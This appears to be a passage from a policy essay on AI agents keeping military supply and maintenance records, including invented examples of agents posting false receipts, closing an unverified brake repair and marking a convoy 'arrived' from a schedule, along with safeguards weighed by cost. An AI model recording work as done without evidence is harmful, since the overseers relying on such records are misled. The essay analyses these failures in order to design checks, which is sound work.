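The record may be wrong even if the pallet turns up without anyone looking for it. Suppose it reaches the warehouse on day 30, and the clerk can't find an open order for it. If the clerk posts a second receipt under a local number, the record will show 80 alternators when only 40 are on the shelf.

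### A brake repair and a convoy

Agents could make the same mistake with maintenance and movement records. For example, a mechanic might fit new brake parts to a truck and go off shift before anyone has inspected the work. The supply record would show that the warehouse issued the parts, and the mechanic would have entered four hours of labour. An agent might take these entries as proof that the repair is finished and close the work order.

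Both entries are true, but neither shows that the brakes work. This error is harder to discover than a missing alternator because the truck is there and the engine starts. A supervisor could have inspected the brakes in a few minutes. Without that inspection, the unit counts the truck as ready, and the brakes may not get a real test until a driver is on a hill.

A false arrival record for a convoy can cause problems within hours. Suppose six trucks are due at a base at 14:00. No driver has reported in, but an agent marks the convoy "arrived" at 14:00 based on the schedule. The convoy has stopped 40 miles away because a truck has a broken axle. If the entry had stayed open, a dispatcher would probably have called the drivers at 14:30. Instead, the dispatcher turns to other work, and a planner assigns the six trucks to another journey at 16:00.

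The convoy's false arrival can also lead to false receipts. If another agent updates stock from the movement record, it may post the cargo of all six trucks as received at the base. A supervisor would then find two records that agree, although both depend on the same timetable.

### Why this is the reverse of 1991 and 2003

In the two Iraq campaigns, unrecorded arrivals led to duplicate orders, which took up space on ships and aircraft. A false receipt instead leaves the unit with neither the part nor an order on its way.

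A supply manager who sees three orders for the same fuel pump can tell that something is wrong and call the unit. A false receipt hides the problem because it marks the order as filled. A report that ranks warehouses from fewest unfilled orders to most would then put the one with the empty alternator shelf near the top.

Better asset visibility could spread the error. If a second unit runs out of alternators, a manager may find the 40 on the screen and tell the unit to collect some. A driver then makes a long trip to an empty shelf. This couldn't have happened in 1991, because managers couldn't see what other units had in stock.

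False receipts could also bring back the old problem of mechanics distrusting supply records. Mechanics who have found an empty shelf a few times will probably stop believing a record that says a part is "on hand". They may order spares early or hide a few in a toolbox. The military would then have overstated stock in some places and duplicate orders in others, and managers would find it hard to tell which error they had.

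### Rules for what agents may post

The warehouse in the example could have prevented the false receipt or found it sooner in several ways, but each has a drawback. The figures below are also invented and assume a warehouse that receives 300 deliveries a day.

#### Agents draft receipts and people post them

Under this rule, the agent drafts the receipt by filling in the document number, item and quantity, and a clerk posts it. A clerk who knows no truck came on day 20 would reject the draft. The rule fits Roberts's view that AI should support decisions, and it resembles the Army's maintenance pilot, in which supervisors vet the faults soldiers record.

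The cost depends on what the clerk does before approving. Reading each draft for one minute takes five hours a day in total. Counting the goods for six minutes takes much longer:

300 deliveries × 6 minutes = 1,800 minutes, or 30 hours

Thirty hours is nearly four people's working day. Much of this work isn't new, since warehouse staff should already be checking deliveries. But a manager who bought the agent to save those hours will be tempted to keep only the one-minute reading, and a clerk who approves 300 drafts a day from a screen adds very little evidence about the goods.

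The warehouse could leave the quantity blank in the draft, so the clerk has to count before seeing the expected number. This makes careless approval harder, but it also slows every correct delivery.

Staff may not be available to review drafts. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) takes that description from an IT official at the US Agriculture Department. That department is civilian, but the distribution centre in Kuwait was also badly short of staff in 2003. When staff are short, drafts pile up, and a mechanic may have to wait for a part that is already in the building.

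#### A receipt needs a scan or a named person

The warehouse's software could reject any receipt that lacks evidence from the warehouse itself, either a scan of the label made there after the shipment date or a count of the goods by a named person there. The alternator receipt would fail because its only scan came from the hub. This check suits a deterministic program, which needs only to compare two locations and two dates.

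The person named in the record must have seen the goods. If the agent posts receipts under the login of the clerk on duty, the record will name as a witness someone who may not have seen the goods.

A local scan prevents the mistake about the hub, but it doesn't prove what is in the box. It also requires working scanners. If they fail for five days, the warehouse will have 1,500 unscanned deliveries on top of its normal work. Mahoney reports that Roberts is concerned about adversaries cutting the connections that AI tools need, so a long failure is most likely in a war, when units most need their parts.

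A strict rule would then recreate the conditions of 2003, with goods in the warehouse and no receipts for them. Staff could keep issuing parts on paper and enter the receipts later, or scan offline, as soldiers already can with the ParaLine inventory app. A loose rule that lets the agent post without a scan whenever the network is down would give it the most freedom when nobody can check its work. A safer exception would let a person, rather than the agent, post without a scan, and would mark those receipts for a count once the network is back.

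#### An "unconfirmed" status

The agent could also record what it has learned without calling it a receipt. On day 20 it would enter "40 reported at theatre hub, unconfirmed", with the time and source of the report. The 40 alternators would stay in the due-in column, the truck would stay on "awaiting parts", and the supplier's follow-up would continue. The inventory position would still be 39, so the software wouldn't order duplicates. The Defense Logistics Agency's acknowledgment code for goods still in transit works similarly.

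This seems the best default for an agent. Planners learn that the alternators are in the theatre, and nobody sends a mechanic to collect parts that aren't on the shelf. If the agent is wrong, a later count can correct the status before anyone relies on the alternators being in stock.

The weakness is the backlog. If staff confirm 290 of the 300 daily deliveries, ten remain unconfirmed each day:

10 × 250 working days = 2,500 a year

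After a few months, most people will have learned to ignore "unconfirmed", as F-35 squadrons learned to ignore false warnings, because it usually means that the goods have arrived but nobody has done the paperwork. A manager may also want the software to turn old entries into receipts after, say, 60 days. That would clear the screen but create false receipts for the shipments that had been missing longest. When an entry has been open for 60 days, someone needs to look for the goods.

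#### Shelf counts

Random counts don't rely on the agent, the scanner or the shipping message. Suppose the warehouse stocks 5,000 kinds of part and staff count 50 of them each day, chosen at random. The alternators have a 1 percent chance of a count on any day. The chance that staff would have found the empty shelf in the 21 days before the mechanic asked is:

1 − 0.99²¹ ≈ 0.19, or 19%

So random counts would usually miss the error until after it had caused harm. Staff would find it much sooner if they first counted items for which the agent had posted a receipt without a local scan. They should count without seeing the recorded balance, since a person who expects 40 boxes may not notice that there are only 38.

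Random counts are more useful for measuring how often the agent is wrong. If staff promptly check 300 of its receipts, randomly chosen, and find none false, the true rate of false receipts is probably below 1 percent, because at a 1 percent rate they would have only about a 5 percent chance of finding none.

Whether that is good enough depends on the part. Suppose it costs $5 to check a delivery, and a false receipt for an alternator costs $2,000 in lost truck time and searching:

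$5 ÷ $2,000 = 0.0025, or one in 400

If fewer than one in 400 of the agent's receipts are false, checking every delivery costs more than the errors it prevents. For a helicopter part whose absence costs $200,000, the threshold is one in 40,000, and no practical number of counts could show an agent to be that reliable. The warehouse could therefore let an agent post receipts for cheap bolts and filters after a successful trial, and require a person for helicopter parts, weapons and anything else that could get someone killed.

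### What agents could do without posting receipts

In the Navy and Army cases, there were lists of shipments with no receipt but too few staff to investigate them. An agent could work through such a list every day, comparing each open order with the movement record, finding the last person who handled the goods, and asking that person about them. If the person replied that the goods had come under a document number with a 1 in place of a 0, the agent could propose the match to a clerk.

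The Defense Logistics Agency is planning something similar for its suppliers. *The Digital Quartermaster* (Hayes, 2026) reports that a future version of one of the agency's tools will flag late purchase orders and contact the vendors automatically. Staff have also proposed an AI tool, still in the planning phase in February 2026, that would work with vendors to identify likely delays before they cause back orders.

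Following up on shipments with no recent scans is another good task for an agent. If pallets normally leave the hub within three days, a simple rule can flag one that no one has scanned for eight. A language model is useful after that, because it can read the hub's emails, write a specific question and interpret an untidy answer. It could also warn a unit about to reorder alternators that its first 40 are at the hub. Such warnings would have prevented many of the duplicate orders in 1991.

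An agent that follows up on shipments will sometimes be wrong, but its mistakes do little harm. If it asks about a pallet that left yesterday, someone at the hub loses a few minutes. Too many such questions would become a burden, so the agent might send each hub its questions in one daily message.

The agent would also need to find the right data. Colonel Richard Becker, an Army intelligence official, said in 2026 that the department doesn't have a good grasp of where its data is, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Pentagon Officials Say Agentic AI Success Hinges on Data Integration*. In October, the Defense Logistics Agency was still trying to establish a single authoritative source for its own data. Until it does, an agent may find three different locations for one pallet. The agent can still help by giving a clerk all three locations and the time each was reported.

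Giving one agent access to all these records creates a security risk. At the AI summit that MeriTalk covered, Garrett Lee of the technology company Broadcom described an AI system that combines maintenance, supply and deployment data. The system could predict which units are likely to have readiness problems in the next 60 days, although no single document contains that information. The prediction would be as useful to an enemy as to a commander, so the military would have to protect the agent's reports as well as the underlying records.

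With these limits, the same agent would have marked the alternators as unconfirmed on day 20 and asked the hub on day 23 when they would leave. A worker would have gone to look, found the pallet with the torn label and put it on the next truck. When the pallet reached the warehouse, a clerk would have counted the alternators and posted the receipt.
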